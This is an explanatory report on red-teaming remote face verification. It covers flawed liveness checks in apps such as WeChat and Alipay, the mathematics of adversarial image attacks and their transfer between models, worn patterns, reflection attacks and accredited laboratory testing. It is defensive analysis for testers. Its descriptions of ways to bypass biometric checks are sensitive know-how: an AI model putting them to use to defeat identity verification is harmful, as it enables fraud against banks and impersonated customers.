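Zhang's team, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, collected 43,422 popular Android apps in May 2021. About 70% came from the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi's app store and the rest from Google Play. The team's software, XFVSChecker, selected the apps that requested access to both the camera and the internet. It then searched these apps and their privacy policies for words such as "liveness" and "verify", and kept the apps whose relevant code was concentrated in one place.

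This left 2,273 apps, and the team checked 100 of them at random. It triggered a face check in 89 and found online evidence of one in another six. The other five contained an unused face verification kit and processed faces only for features such as beauty filters. Removing apps of that type left 2,213, or 5.1% of the original collection. All but 78 came from Xiaomi's store, so the study is mainly about China.

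The 5.1% includes every app that offered face verification, whether or not it had flaws. To look for flaws, the team chose more than 80 well-known apps that used the most common kits, with at least three apps per kit. XFVSChecker ran the apps' face checks on altered phones to test whether the apps would detect the alterations. Security experts then tested the liveness checks and the messages to the server largely by hand. The team used its own devices and test accounts, and recorded a demonstration of an attack on each of 12 representative apps.

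Every app the team analysed was vulnerable to at least one of four attacks. One of the four is replacing the camera's output, as iProov's red team did. Zhang and colleagues considered all 12 representative apps vulnerable to that in theory, given a good enough video, which makes the overall result less damning. It is the only attack they list for the shopping app Taobao. Eight of the 12 apps could be made to accept one person's liveness check together with another person's face, which is a more informative result.

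### What the servers took on trust

The simplest mistake is to rely on a liveness result computed on the phone. The American financial company USAA asked customers to blink, but only the phone checked whether they did. An attacker who disabled that check needed just one photo of the victim. A server can prevent this by running its own liveness detection on the pictures it receives.

A server may also fail to check that the person who passed the liveness check is the person in the picture it matches. An attacker can then perform the movements on camera but submit a photo of the victim for matching. The server can prevent this by taking the picture for matching from the same video it checked for liveness.

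Alipay had protected itself fairly well against both of these attacks. It asked for random movements and used checksums (short codes calculated from a file) to detect replaced pictures. But its face check, supplied by ZOLOZ, had an optional mode that required no movement. Ordinary customers never encountered this mode, but the server did not block it, so an attacker could switch it on and face a much weaker check. The server should record which check it requested and reject the result of any other. Ant Group's laboratory had been using robotic arms since 2020, but testing masks in more positions would not have revealed a mode that the app never normally used.

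The Hong Kong team found similar problems in the kits. Some let the phone change the list of movements or the score needed to pass, and some accepted an empty list. Others encrypted the liveness result but left the accompanying picture unprotected, so an attacker could replace the picture. The kit should authenticate the result and the picture as a single message, so that changing either makes the message invalid.

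Authentication by the phone protects the data from someone who intercepts it, but gives much less protection from the person holding the phone, who may be able to get the phone to authenticate a false picture. Zhang's team did something similar with WeChat, whose app calculated valid checksums for the replacement pictures.

Some of the kits' other defences guarded against the wrong attacks. Wang and colleagues describe kits that collected data from the phone's sensors to detect simulated phones, but this does not stop an attacker who uses a real phone. Some servers checked for signs that a photo had been scanned, but an attacker with the original image file can send a picture without those signs.

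### Eleven of 18 kits

CUHK (2023), the university's statement on the research, reports security flaws in 11 of the 18 kits, which included products from industry leaders. The flaws could let an attacker bypass liveness detection using only still photos of the victim.

The team then scanned 18,096 apps to count how many contained these kits. Many apps disguise their code, so the team looked for files included with the kits, such as face models and licences. *Living a Lie* (2024), the team's later paper, reports that 802 apps contained a recognised kit and had more than 100 million downloads between them. About 300 of the 802 contained a vulnerable kit.

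An attacker might not have been able to get into all 300, because some apps may have used the kit safely or repeated its checks on their own servers. Some of the other 500 may also have been vulnerable, because an app can misuse a sound kit. Zhang's tests of complete apps are better evidence about actual break-ins, while the Hong Kong study is more useful for finding where the mistakes began.

### WeChat's three repairs

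WeChat originally ran a fairly demanding liveness check on the phone and a weak one on the server. Zhang's team passed the phone's check with one face and submitted a different face to the server. WeChat fixed this, but the team bypassed that fix and the next one.

| Stage | What the server checked | What it still took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | The submitted pictures, with weak liveness detection | That the pictures showed the person who had passed the phone's check |
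| After the first repair | That a video and the pictures showed the same face | That the video showed a live person |
| After the second repair | Liveness, from the reflection of randomly coloured light | That the phone had kept the colours random |

The first repair blocked the attack the researchers had reported, but it relied on a video that nobody had checked for liveness. The second fixed that but added considerable load to WeChat's server, which now had to run liveness models for its own users and for many smaller apps inside WeChat. In the third, WeChat strengthened the server's check again and added other risk checks to prevent the loss of randomness.

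Zhang and colleagues then found their attacks very hard to carry out, though they thought someone who tampered with the camera hardware might still succeed. If WeChat had tested its first repair only by repeating the original attack, it would have concluded the problem was solved.

### Disclosure and repair

Zhang's team found the first flaw in May 2021 and contacted the makers of the apps and the kits. It also reported the Chinese cases to China's national vulnerability database, which coordinated emergency repairs. The database issued 14 records, with repair dates from November 2021 to September 2022, and named one of them its most valuable vulnerability of 2021. Alibaba, Baidu and FaceTec invited the researchers to retest their products.

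The makers had fixed all the flaws described in the paper by the time it came out. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether flaws were also fixed in the other apps they analysed, or in the many others that used the same kits. The database's records will stay confidential for ten years, so outsiders cannot easily check what changed.

Most makers chose some combination of better detection of altered phones, less predictable liveness checks, blocking of suspicious requests and a second proof of identity, such as a texted code. Few adopted secure cameras or moved the face check into protected hardware, partly because many phones did not support these measures. The makers' fixes made the attacks harder, but the server still relied on a phone that an attacker could control.

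The Hong Kong team also contacted the software companies. CUHK does not report that any of them fixed their kits.

After a kit is fixed, each app's developer still has to adopt the new version. Researchers who find a flaw in a kit therefore need to warn both its maker, who can fix the source of the problem, and the app developers, because hundreds of apps may otherwise stay exposed. This can take a lot of work. In *Okara* (2026), a study of insecure connections in Android apps, the researchers found thousands of vulnerable apps. They had to collect contact details for app developers and library makers, and sent each contact up to three emails.

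### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies suggest that these checks are still fairly easy to bypass, but give less detail about the cause. In November 2026, Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo released the results of eight months of research on eight banking and fintech apps and five biometric kits for Android. Laskov (2026) reports in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* that all of them were vulnerable to at least one bypass. In this short summary, Laskov does not say how many bypasses relied on deepfakes and how many on mistakes like Alipay's.

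The app-testing company Ostorlab ran a larger audit, covering 2,686 banking apps (Udinmwen, *Over 35% of Android banking apps have biometric logins*, 2026). Of the Android apps, 35.1% let someone skip the biometric check, and only 4.9% of apps used passkeys (MovilZona, *Una de cada tres apps bancarias para Android tiene un fallo*, 2026). Biometric logins include fingerprints, so the 35.1% is not a failure rate for face verification.

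Passkeys avoid the flaw of accepting a bare "yes" from the phone as proof that the owner passed a check. The phone keeps a secret key in protected hardware and uses it only after the owner passes a check, such as a face scan. The server then verifies a signature made with the key, which an attacker's phone cannot produce. Zhang and colleagues recommended this approach for most apps. But passkeys tie the customer to a particular device and do not give the bank a picture of the face, so they are little help when a bank needs to compare a new customer with a passport.

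Promon's *App Threat Report Q4 2025* (2025) says that attacks on the app itself are the most common kind of attack on banks' face checks. Promon sells app protection, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

### Why the supplier's tests and the customer's tests both pass

Suppose a bank buys a kit that returns a sealed result, which the bank should send to the supplier's server for checking, and an unprotected picture. The bank's developers overlook the sealed result and send only the picture for matching. In their tests, the app admits a genuine customer and rejects someone holding up a photo, just as it would if they had used the kit correctly, because nobody has tampered with the test phones.

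The supplier tests the kit too, probably in a sample app that uses it correctly, and also finds nothing wrong. Measuring the model's error rates more precisely would not help either of them. The attack would have worked even if USAA's blink check had an APCER of 0%, because the attacker's picture never went through the check.

Sometimes a third company is involved. Wang and colleagues describe a composite of several real cases, in which a technology company supplied a library to help financial apps connect securely to banking services, but the library used the face kit insecurely. The researchers blame both the library's maker and the face recognition company, which had left an insecure option available and made its own design mistakes. The app's owner may know very little about any of this. *AndroScanner* (2026) notes that even security-conscious developers may not know which servers their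 third-party libraries contact.

Split ownership cannot fully explain these flaws. Ant Group owned both Alipay and ZOLOZ, and Baidu's app used Baidu's own kit, yet both apps had them. A single company can have one team that tests the model and another that tests the app, with nobody responsible for the messages between them.

Specialists in face recognition may also concentrate on the problem they know best. In *Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems*, a paper from Amazon's cloud business, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) observe that existing approaches mainly look for fakes within individual frames. Someone who has spent years on that problem will naturally test a product with harder pictures.

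Some companies may also have known about the weaknesses and accepted them. WeChat may have deliberately kept its server check weak to save money. Neither study can show whether internal testers missed a flaw or reported it to managers who decided not to fix it.

### What an internal team would need

The team needs the released app, a working server, test accounts and phones that it can alter freely. It also needs permission to change the messages between the phone and the server, which may require agreement from the supplier and any company in between.

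Most of the tests would check whether the server refuses things it should never accept:

- a liveness result that it cannot verify for itself
- a picture of someone other than the person who passed the liveness check
- a result produced with movements, thresholds or modes that it did not choose
- a result from an earlier session
- a request from an old version of the app with a known flaw

These tests cost less than making masks, and their results are easier to interpret. A liveness model may accept a mask once in 20 attempts, but a server that doesn't check which mode the phone used will normally fail the test every time. The team can therefore automate the tests and run them before each release of the app, the kit or the server. It still needs people to try new attacks on each repair, as WeChat's experience shows.

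The supplier should run the same tests on its sample app and give them to customers to run on their own apps. The contract should also name the company responsible for the connection between the supplier's software and the customer's app. Otherwise, when a test fails, each company can point out that its own part works.

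## Hired specialists: computed images and worn patterns

Even if a server rejects every tampered message, a skilled attacker can compute a picture that makes its face model give the wrong answer. This takes machine learning knowledge that people who make masks or take apart phone apps may not have, so companies sometimes hire specialists. Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, attacked a face verification system this way, and MITRE's AI red team did the same to a commercial face identification service. Neither published a success rate.

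### Advai's assessment

Advai tested whether a fraudster could get past the system's face matching or liveness detection. It used fake images and "feature space attacks", which presumably try to move the feature vector towards that of a chosen person. In *Robustness Assessment of a Facial Verification System Against Adversarial Attacks*, its own account on the British government's website, Advai criticises the usual practice of testing on unaltered pictures and reporting only an accuracy score.

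Advai found that the model was biased on features such as beards, glasses and a person's sex. It also identified features that had "led to successful manipulation", so at least some of the attacks seem to have worked. A blue team can start with findings like these. If a model relies too heavily on glasses, an attacker may be able to change the score substantially by wearing a pair, and the model may also mistake customers with similar glasses for one another. Advai recommended more diverse training data to fill the gaps its analysis had found. It also mentioned "operational boundaries", meaning limits on when to use the system.

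Advai does not disclose the client's name, the number of attacks, whether it had the model's parameters, or whether it repeated the attacks after the repairs. It is also unclear whether the client was a buyer or the model's maker. Advai writes that its ratings can help non-technical people choose a supplier, which suggests that a buyer paid for the work, but the advice on training data would be more useful to the maker.

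Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a list of the features that fool a model would help fraudsters until the maker fixed it. But success rates before and after the repair would reveal very little. Advai lists a "demonstrated comparative advantage" among the benefits for its client, and a client hoping for that has little reason to publish a bad result. Publication on a government website does not verify the findings, because the account belongs to a government portfolio that invites organisations to upload their own examples, according to OECD's *Advai*, a copy of the account.

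### MITRE's exercise

MITRE's team wanted the identification service to mistake one person for another specific person. According to PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, the team had a valid account that let it send pictures to the service and receive answers. The team built a substitute model, computed a visual pattern that fooled the substitute, and made a physical version of the pattern, which caused the real service to make the intended mistakes.

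The team computed the pattern to work on average across many simulated changes in the view, because a pattern that works from only one position is of little use on a moving person. MITRE files the technique under *Physical Countermeasures*, which covers patterns on stickers and T-shirts as well as disguises, and it is not clear which of these the team used.

The public record does not identify the service or the number of patterns and people the team tried. The description would fit anything from one success on one face in one room to a pattern that worked almost every time. The record also lists no repairs specific to the service and does not show whether its owner had invited the test. PromptRiskDB dates the exercise to 2020, so the owner has probably replaced the model since.

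Despite these gaps, MITRE's exercise is better evidence than Advai's about what an outsider can do, because the team succeeded with an ordinary customer's access. Two obvious precautions are to limit how many pictures an account can submit and to withhold exact similarity scores, which an attacker could use to improve a pattern.

### How small changes add up

Suppose *f(x)* is the feature vector that the network produces from a picture *x*, and *r* is the stored vector of the person the attacker wants to impersonate. The attacker looks for a change *d* to the picture that makes the similarity *s* as high as possible:

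maximise s(f(x + d), r), with |dᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here *dᵢ* is the change to one colour value of one pixel, and *ε* is the largest change allowed. A small *ε* keeps the picture looking almost the same to a person. Someone who wants to avoid recognition would instead make the similarity to their own stored vector as low as possible.

To choose the changes, the attacker calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that show how fast the similarity rises as each colour value increases. If *gᵢ* is the gradient for value *i*, then for small changes:

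rise in similarity ≈ g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

The best use of the allowance is to add *ε* to every value with a positive gradient and subtract *ε* from every value with a negative gradient. All the terms are then positive, and the similarity rises by *ε* times the sum of the gradients' sizes.

A picture of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours has 37,632 values. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, *ε* is 0.01 and every gradient has a size of 0.001. Changing one value by *ε* in the direction that raises the similarity adds only 0.00001, but changing all of them this way adds about 0.38. In the earlier example with two-number vectors, that would raise the stranger's score from 0.60 to 0.98, above the threshold of 0.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the similarity by about 0.002, which is why ordinary camera noise does not cause the same problem.

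The calculation assumes that the gradient stays constant as the picture changes. In a real network the gradient changes too, so attackers usually take many small steps and recalculate it after each one.

### Why an attack on one model can fool another

An attacker needs the model's parameters to calculate its gradient directly. MITRE's team did not have them, but its substitute model was similar enough for the attack to work. Face recognition networks trained on similar photographs tend to rely on some of the same features, so a change that fools one often shifts another's output in the same direction.

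The attack's success depends heavily on how similar the two models are. Suppose their gradients are the same size everywhere but agree in direction for only 90% of the values. The other 10% of the changes then work against the attacker and cancel another 10%, which leaves 80% of the effect. The stranger's score reaches about 0.90, right at the threshold. If the gradients agree for 60% of the values, 20% of the effect remains and the score reaches about 0.68, while at 50% agreement the attack has no effect.

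*Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) describes the difficulty as overfitting to the substitute. Attackers respond by computing one picture against several substitutes or by varying the picture randomly at each step. The blue team's retrained model had similarly overfit to the red team's screens.

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that measured how well such attacks transfer. The organisers computed adversarial examples against a public model and tried them on models that teams had entered. The final test used 220,000 impersonation attempts, made with two methods, on good-quality pictures resembling visa photos. Against the winning entry, one method succeeded in 6.1% of attempts and the other in 19.8%.

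For all three entries that worked reasonably well on unaltered pictures, the same methods succeeded about twice as often at preventing recognition as at impersonation. This makes sense because someone avoiding recognition only has to get away from their own vector, in any direction, rather than reach another person's. These attacks are therefore a greater concern for police using a watchlist than for a bank.

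### What the attack loses on the way

The competition's attacks were submitted as files, but a worn pattern has to work after it has been printed and captured by a camera. A printer cannot reproduce every colour, the camera blurs fine detail, and a shadow can change the picture by far more than *ε*. Attackers therefore tend to make strong, visible changes to a small area, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses. A border guard might notice these, but nobody is watching when a customer opens a bank account at home.

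Even a picture sent as a file goes through preprocessing, in which the software finds the face, crops it and resizes it. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters, using 3,000 pictures of 300 celebrities and three methods for avoiding recognition. They kept the recognition model the same and changed only the software around it.

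When the attacker and the system used the same program to find the face, the attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. When they used different programs, success fell to as little as 22%, because the new crop moved the computed changes and altered which parts of the face the model relied on. The resizing method made little difference.

But a company can't count on this protection. Three of the seven face-finding programs cropped faces so similarly that attacks made for one worked at least 98% of the time on the other two. Croft and colleagues improved the attacks by computing each picture to work against several programs, which in one case raised success from 66% to 90%. They did not test impersonation, which a changed crop might disrupt more because it requires a more exact result.

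Liveness detection is another obstacle. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, it catches a substantial number of adversarial examples before they reach the matcher, and most earlier research did not account for it. The paper presents an attack that uses the gradients of a substitute matcher and a substitute liveness model together. This is harder than attacking one model because a change that helps against one may hurt against the other. The attack still outperformed earlier ones, which is another reason to test the matcher and liveness detection together.

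### What an internal team can do with the real model

An internal team can use the product's own parameters to calculate the real gradient, which in the toy example means reaching 0.98 instead of 0.68. The team can also include the company's face-finding software and liveness detection in the calculation. It can see the exact score after every step, whereas Bkav and WIRED learned only whether the iPhone had unlocked.

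The team should attack the whole system even when it has access to every component. Croft and colleagues found that the computed changes could shift the crop slightly, which weakened two of their three attacks. A team that tested only on already cropped faces would overestimate its success.

When such an attack succeeds, the team can estimate an outsider's chances by repeating it with less information. *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for testing face recognition, separates what an attacker knows about the training data from what they know about the network's design. A company could apply this distinction by computing attacks on its product using the real model, then a substitute trained on the same data, and finally a public model. If the success rate fell from 95% with the real model to 3% with the public one, the parameters would be worth guarding closely. If it fell only to 60%, keeping them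 secret would offer little protection and the model would need repair.

Products that run on a phone need more caution. The Hong Kong researchers identified face verification kits partly by the model files inside apps. An attacker who extracts a working model from such a file has the same gradients as the internal team, at least for the part of the check that runs on the phone.

Even a failed white-box attack does not prove that the model is safe. Some defences make the model's gradient useless for finding an attack without removing the weakness, so a gradient-based search fails while an image computed against a substitute model still works. The team should try both methods.

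These searches are slow. *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) offers a faster alternative called RobFace, a fixed set of 26,336 test pictures covering eight kinds of change, including glasses, masks, lighting and pose. Zhang and Sun chose the pictures so that the scores would agree with those from a full white-box search. They used five models to make the selection and others to check it. Across all the models, the correlation was between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the kind of change, and the tests took about 0.3% as long as the full search. When they chose the glasses pictures at random, the correlation for glasses was only 0.19.

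A high correlation means RobFace ranks models in roughly the right order, though its scores can be too high or too low. RobFace also doesn't need the models' parameters, so a bank could use it to compare suppliers. But the bank should look at the scores for each category, because one model was among the best at coping with changes of pose and among the worst with glasses.

Zhang and Sun also showed that a supplier could easily cheat by training a model on the public test pictures. When they did this, the model's score for glasses rose from 0 to 0.98. It scored 0.52 on a fresh set made by the same procedure from a different random starting point. The training had made the model more robust, but nearly half of the apparent gain came from learning those particular pictures. A red team that uses RobFace should therefore generate its own set and keep it secret.

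### A reflected face

Some attacks on the matcher require no calculation. In *Ghost Attack* (October 2026), Fitzsimmons and Czajka described one based on a Victorian stage illusion, in which a sheet of glass reflects one person's face over another's so that the camera records a blend of the two. They tested 8,482 video frames involving 100 identities on five public matchers and reported an IAPAR of up to 32.75%.

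That figure comes from the most vulnerable matcher at a false match rate of 5%, which is 500 times looser than NIST's limit of 1 in 10,000. Most of the acceptances were matches to someone other than the attacker or the target.

| Matcher | IAPAR at 5% false matches | Matched the target | IAPAR at 1% false matches | Matched the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 32.75% | 6.73% | 13.67% | 0.00% |
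| VGG-Face | 26.70% | 6.07% | 2.84% | 2.84% |
| buffalo_l | 9.30% | 9.30% | 7.26% | 7.26% |
| AdaFace | 8.35% | 8.35% | 5.52% | 5.52% |
| MagFace | 0.55% | 0.47% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

A match to a third person doesn't help a thief who has claimed the target's identity, though it could lead police to the wrong person. For a bank, the results for buffalo_l are more worrying than ArcFace's 32.75%, because every acceptance was a match to the target and tightening the threshold helped only a little. MagFace resisted the attack best but also failed to match 14.8% of genuine pictures.

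The evidence on liveness detection is weaker. Three detectors accepted between 80% and 96% of the attack frames as live. But Fitzsimmons and Czajka used faces on a laptop screen in place of live people, and the detectors also accepted 90% to 95% of these faces without the reflection. A detector working properly in these conditions should have rejected the laptop images as presentation attacks. Two of the three detectors were less likely to accept a frame as live when the reflection was present.

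Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that live volunteers would not change their main conclusions. This may be true of the matching results but is hard to accept for liveness detection. The IAPAR also seems to cover all the frames, including those that liveness detection would have stopped. An internal team could settle the question for its own product fairly easily by putting colleagues in front of the camera and using the product's normal threshold.

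### How practitioners rate the threat

Researchers often judge an adversarial attack by how hard it is to see, but people who work in the industry seem to care more about how easy it is to carry out. *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face* (2024), written partly by staff of the Chinese company Ping An Technology, reports a survey in which practitioners considered visible but simple attacks more dangerous than carefully hidden ones. The survey had only 40 or 50 respondents (the paper's text and its table disagree), and it measured opinions rather than actual thefts. Still, the opinion is reasonable, because no bystander is present during a remote check to notice a visible attack.

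The study also tested a simple attack of this kind, in which the attacker shows the camera a printed photo under coloured light. It had a fooling rate of more than 96% in the laboratory but succeeded only 10.6% and 3.2% of the time against two commercial products. Commercial systems have defences that research models lack, so a laboratory figure can greatly exaggerate the danger to a particular product. Even a 3.2% success rate matters, though, because the attack is very easy to repeat.

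### Which defences help

In adversarial training, the blue team computes attacks against its own model and trains the model to resist them. Zhang and Sun's experiment shows that this can work, since the score was 0.52 on fresh pictures, compared with 0 originally. But the adversarially trained entry in the 2025 competition came last.

| Defence | Equal error rate on unaltered pictures | Success of the two impersonation methods |
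|---|---|---|
| Blurring the picture | 4.1% | 6.1% and 19.8% |
| Removing noise with another network | 12.9% | 10.9% and 13.9% |
| Adversarial training | 39.2% | 47.1% and 46.8% |

This is not a fair test of adversarial training, because the last entry could barely tell people apart even without an attack, while the winner had started with a network already trained on a large collection of faces. A useful comparison would apply each defence to the same network.

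Blurring smooths away fine changes before they reach the matcher. But the organisers computed their attacks without knowing which defences the teams would use. An attacker who expects blurring can include it in the calculation, and one of the methods Croft and colleagues tested already does. The winning entry also did badly against cruder damage. A grid of black lines prevented recognition in 71% of attempts, although this would help only someone who wanted to avoid recognition.

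Input checks are meant to detect and reject altered pictures. The competition's best detector missed only 0.19% of attacks but rejected 3.47% of unaltered pictures, a serious drawback for a bank if such attacks are rare. Another entry rejected only 0.43% of unaltered pictures but missed 8.73% of attacks, largely because it often missed the black grid, which was absent from its training data. A bank could use such a detector to request a second check instead of refusing the customer outright.

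A company can also combine models, so that an attacker has to fool all of them with one picture. This helps most when the models differ, because two matchers trained on the same faces may have such similar gradients that a picture computed for one usually fools the other. Before the company pays to run a second model, the red team should compute attacks against the first and count how many also fool the second. It should also measure how many customers the combined system wrongly rejects. If each model wrongly rejects 1% of customers and both have to accept a customer, the system could wrongly reject up to 2%.

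## Accredited laboratories and government tests

Advai and MITRE designed their own attacks, so a bank could not use their findings to compare two suppliers. Accredited laboratories follow published methods instead. They test for presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the testing part of the international standard, and for injection attacks under CEN/TS 18099, a technical specification from CEN, the European standards body. Demand for both kinds of test is rising in Europe, partly because some providers of electronic signatures and similar services face a deadline for such tests at the end of 2026 (Singal, 2026, *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*).

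### How a laboratory tests for presentation attacks

The laboratory first decides whether to test liveness detection alone, liveness detection with the camera, or the whole system including the matcher. It then chooses attack types and makes fakes of several people for each type. Testers present the fakes repeatedly and record the decisions, then do the same with genuine users. They report an APCER for each attack type and a BPCER, or an IAPAR if they tested the whole system.

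ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) explains how to measure and report these errors but sets no pass mark, so a laboratory could follow it fully and still find that a product accepted every mask. Pass marks come from certification schemes or from guidelines such as NIST's, which recommend an IAPAR below 7%. A company that advertises a test "to ISO 30107-3" therefore says little about how well its product resists attacks unless it also names the attack types and the pass mark.

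Test results also depend on the quality of the fakes. If a mask is so poor that the software does not notice a face, the product has not really detected an attack. The standard has a separate rate for attacks that get no response, and a buyer should check it before relying on a low APCER. For security tests, ISO/IEC suggest assuming that the attacker always has the best possible fake, and then judging how much effort and expertise it would take to make one.

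No laboratory can test every type of attack, because the number of attempts needed grows in proportion to the number of types. For fingerprints, ISO/IEC estimate that existing materials alone could produce tens of thousands of types. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

### How a laboratory tests for injection attacks

CEN published its specification in November 2024. According to its foreword, the specification is provisional, with an initial life of three years, and CEN planned to ask its members after two years whether to turn it into a full European standard. That would put the consultation around November 2026. In mid-2026, ISO/IEC still listed an international version, ISO/IEC 25456, as a working draft. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* describes the European document as the only formal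 specification for such tests currently in operation.

The first international draft, from April 2025, builds on CEN's text and shows how a test works. The figures below come from the draft, so they may change.

The test starts with a "security target", a document that describes the product, the threats it faces and its defences. The maker may write it, but the laboratory must confirm that it covers all the existing threats. Testers then look for a way to get false data into the software. If they find one within the time allowed, they use it to send in different kinds of false image or video. Otherwise, they don't have to send any.

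| Level | Kinds of false image or video | Injection methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | Two or three person-days, or the maker's self-assessment |
| Substantial | At least 10 | At least 2 | 25 person-days |
| High | At least 15 | At least 3 | At least 30 person-days |

A company could meet the basic level without anyone attacking its product. At the two higher levels, the laboratory must include some attacks that the security target does not list, which makes the test harder to prepare for.

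The draft does not use an APCER for injection. If an attack gets through once, the testers have discovered a vulnerability, and if they can repeat it at least once, they have exploited it. They then score the effort involved, with separate points for finding the attack and for repeating it. Here are two invented examples, scored under the draft's rules:

| What the attack takes | Face swap: finding it | Face swap: repeating it | Custom hardware: finding it | Custom hardware: repeating it |
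|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Expertise | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Inside knowledge | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Access to the product | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pictures of the victim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Avoiding human supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **8** | **5** | **23** | **18** |

The face swap scores 13 points, which makes it an easy attack, and a product vulnerable to it would fail at either of the higher levels. The custom hardware scores 41, just above the 40 points at which an attack counts as "high". A product with this weakness would fail at the high level but could still pass at the substantial level, where ISO/IEC class the weakness as "residual risk". A buyer who sees only the certificate would not know about the weakness.

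Four of the 41 points are for inside knowledge. That makes sense for a criminal who would have to steal the design, but a former employee may already know it. For that person the attack would score 37, and the product should fail at the substantial level too. Scores can also fall over time. If someone starts selling a ready-made version of an attack that used to need an expert, a product may no longer deserve its pass even though its code has not changed.

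The laboratory also has to run at least 300 genuine transactions. The share of genuine users rejected must match the figure in the security target, and the draft recommends a maximum of 15%, which is very lenient for a bank. The draft excludes presentation attacks and the testing of cryptographic hardware, such as a chip that signs video at the camera.

*Injection attack* (Carta, 2025) calls this approach "deterministic" and adds that no system is invulnerable. Kévin Carta, who edits both documents, directs CLR Labs, which sells these tests. The approach suits the flaws that university researchers found in payment apps, because attacks using those flaws normally work every time. It is less suited to face swaps, which may get through only once in 50 attempts, so a short test could easily miss them.

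### BixeLab's test of Idemia

In October 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company that sells identity technology to governments, announced "independent validation" of its WebCapture software against deepfakes and other biometric fraud. BixeLab, an Australian laboratory, had tested how well the software detected injection attacks, and the software blocked all of them, according to Burt (2026) in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*. A month earlier, Burt (2026), in *Advance.AI targets regional growth as SE Asia's local IAD provider*, had counted only eight companies that had passed an independent laboratory's injection test.

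"Every attack" could mean a few dozen attempts or several hundred, since BixeLab's tests for other clients have varied that much. In autumn 2025, it made 48 injection attempts on FaceTec's software, using four kinds of false image or video, and none succeeded. For Aware, an American company, it made 600 attempts using ten kinds of false image or video and four injection methods, and none succeeded, according to ID Tech Wire (2026). The other 300 of the 900 scenarios in Aware's test were presumably genuine transactions, which would match the minimum in the international draft.

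The FaceTec test used four kinds of false image and 50 genuine transactions, whereas the draft would require ten kinds and 300 transactions for the substantial level. However, the laboratory may have used broader categories, since it treated "deepfake videos" as one kind, while videos made with different software would count separately under the draft.

BixeLab's *Letter of Confirmation* to FaceTec describes the tests as closely aligned with the European specification, because the American programme that accredits BixeLab did not then accredit any laboratory for tests under that specification. BixeLab calls the letter a "validation summary", not a certification, and the results apply only to the two software versions tested. FaceTec hosts the letter under the title "Level 5 Pass Letter", although the letter mentions no levels and the European specification has only three. Unless the accreditation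 programme has since expanded, the same qualifications apply to Idemia's result.

Idemia's result is still useful because BixeLab's staff are professional testers who did not build the product. Judging by its name, WebCapture also seems to work in web browsers, where the World Economic Forum found that injection tools were more likely to succeed than in apps. But the result does not cover Idemia's other products or how well WebCapture handles masks.

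### How to read zero successes

A test with no successful attacks does not prove that the success rate is zero. Suppose each attempt has the same true chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

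p ≈ 3/n

If none of 150 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the true success rate is about 2%, because at any higher rate a laboratory would have less than a 5% chance of seeing no successes. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 attempts, again with no successes.

These limits apply only to the mix of attacks that the laboratory tried. Criminals will use whichever attack works best, so the limit for each kind of attack is more useful. The table assumes that BixeLab divided its attempts equally among the kinds.

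| Test | Attempts | Upper limit, all attacks together | Upper limit, each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceTec | 48, of 4 kinds | 6% | 22% |
| Textbook example | 150, of 1 kind | 2% | 2% |
| Aware | 600, of 10 kinds | 0.5% | 5% |

The twelve attempts in the FaceTec test are therefore too few to rule out a deepfake that succeeds one time in five. This does not mean that such a deepfake exists, and BixeLab also reviewed code and tried to tamper with the app, which these figures do not reflect. Even the 0.5% for Aware would allow up to 50 successes in 10,000 automated attempts.

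FaceTec's software wrongly rejected a genuine user in one of 50 attempts, or 2%, and accepted that user on a retry. With so few attempts, the true BPCER for a single try could be as high as 9%.

### Why related attempts prove less

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they rarely are. For example, a type of mask might work every time for one person in ten, perhaps because the material suits their skin tone, and never for anyone else. If a laboratory makes masks of three people and presents each one 50 times, it has a 73% chance (0.9³) of picking three people for whom the mask never works. It would then report zero successes in 150 attempts, although the mask works for 10% of the population. With 150 different people, the chance of missing the problem would be negligible.

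In the worst case, when repeats of the same mask always give the same result, the three-person test amounts to three attempts, and the upper limit rises from 2% to 63%. ISO/IEC also write that the uncertainty depends on how many fakes and how many people the testers used. A laboratory that can make only 150 attempts should spread them over as many people as possible.

Survey statisticians' formula for the effective number of results, which helped with Ant Group's robots, is harder to use here because it needs the correlation between repeated attempts. When every attempt fails, the results don't vary, so the laboratory can't estimate the correlation from them. It has to assume a value or borrow one from a test in which some attacks succeeded. If it made ten attempts with each of 15 masks and assumed a correlation of 0.5, the 150 attempts would be equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and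 the limit would be about 10%.

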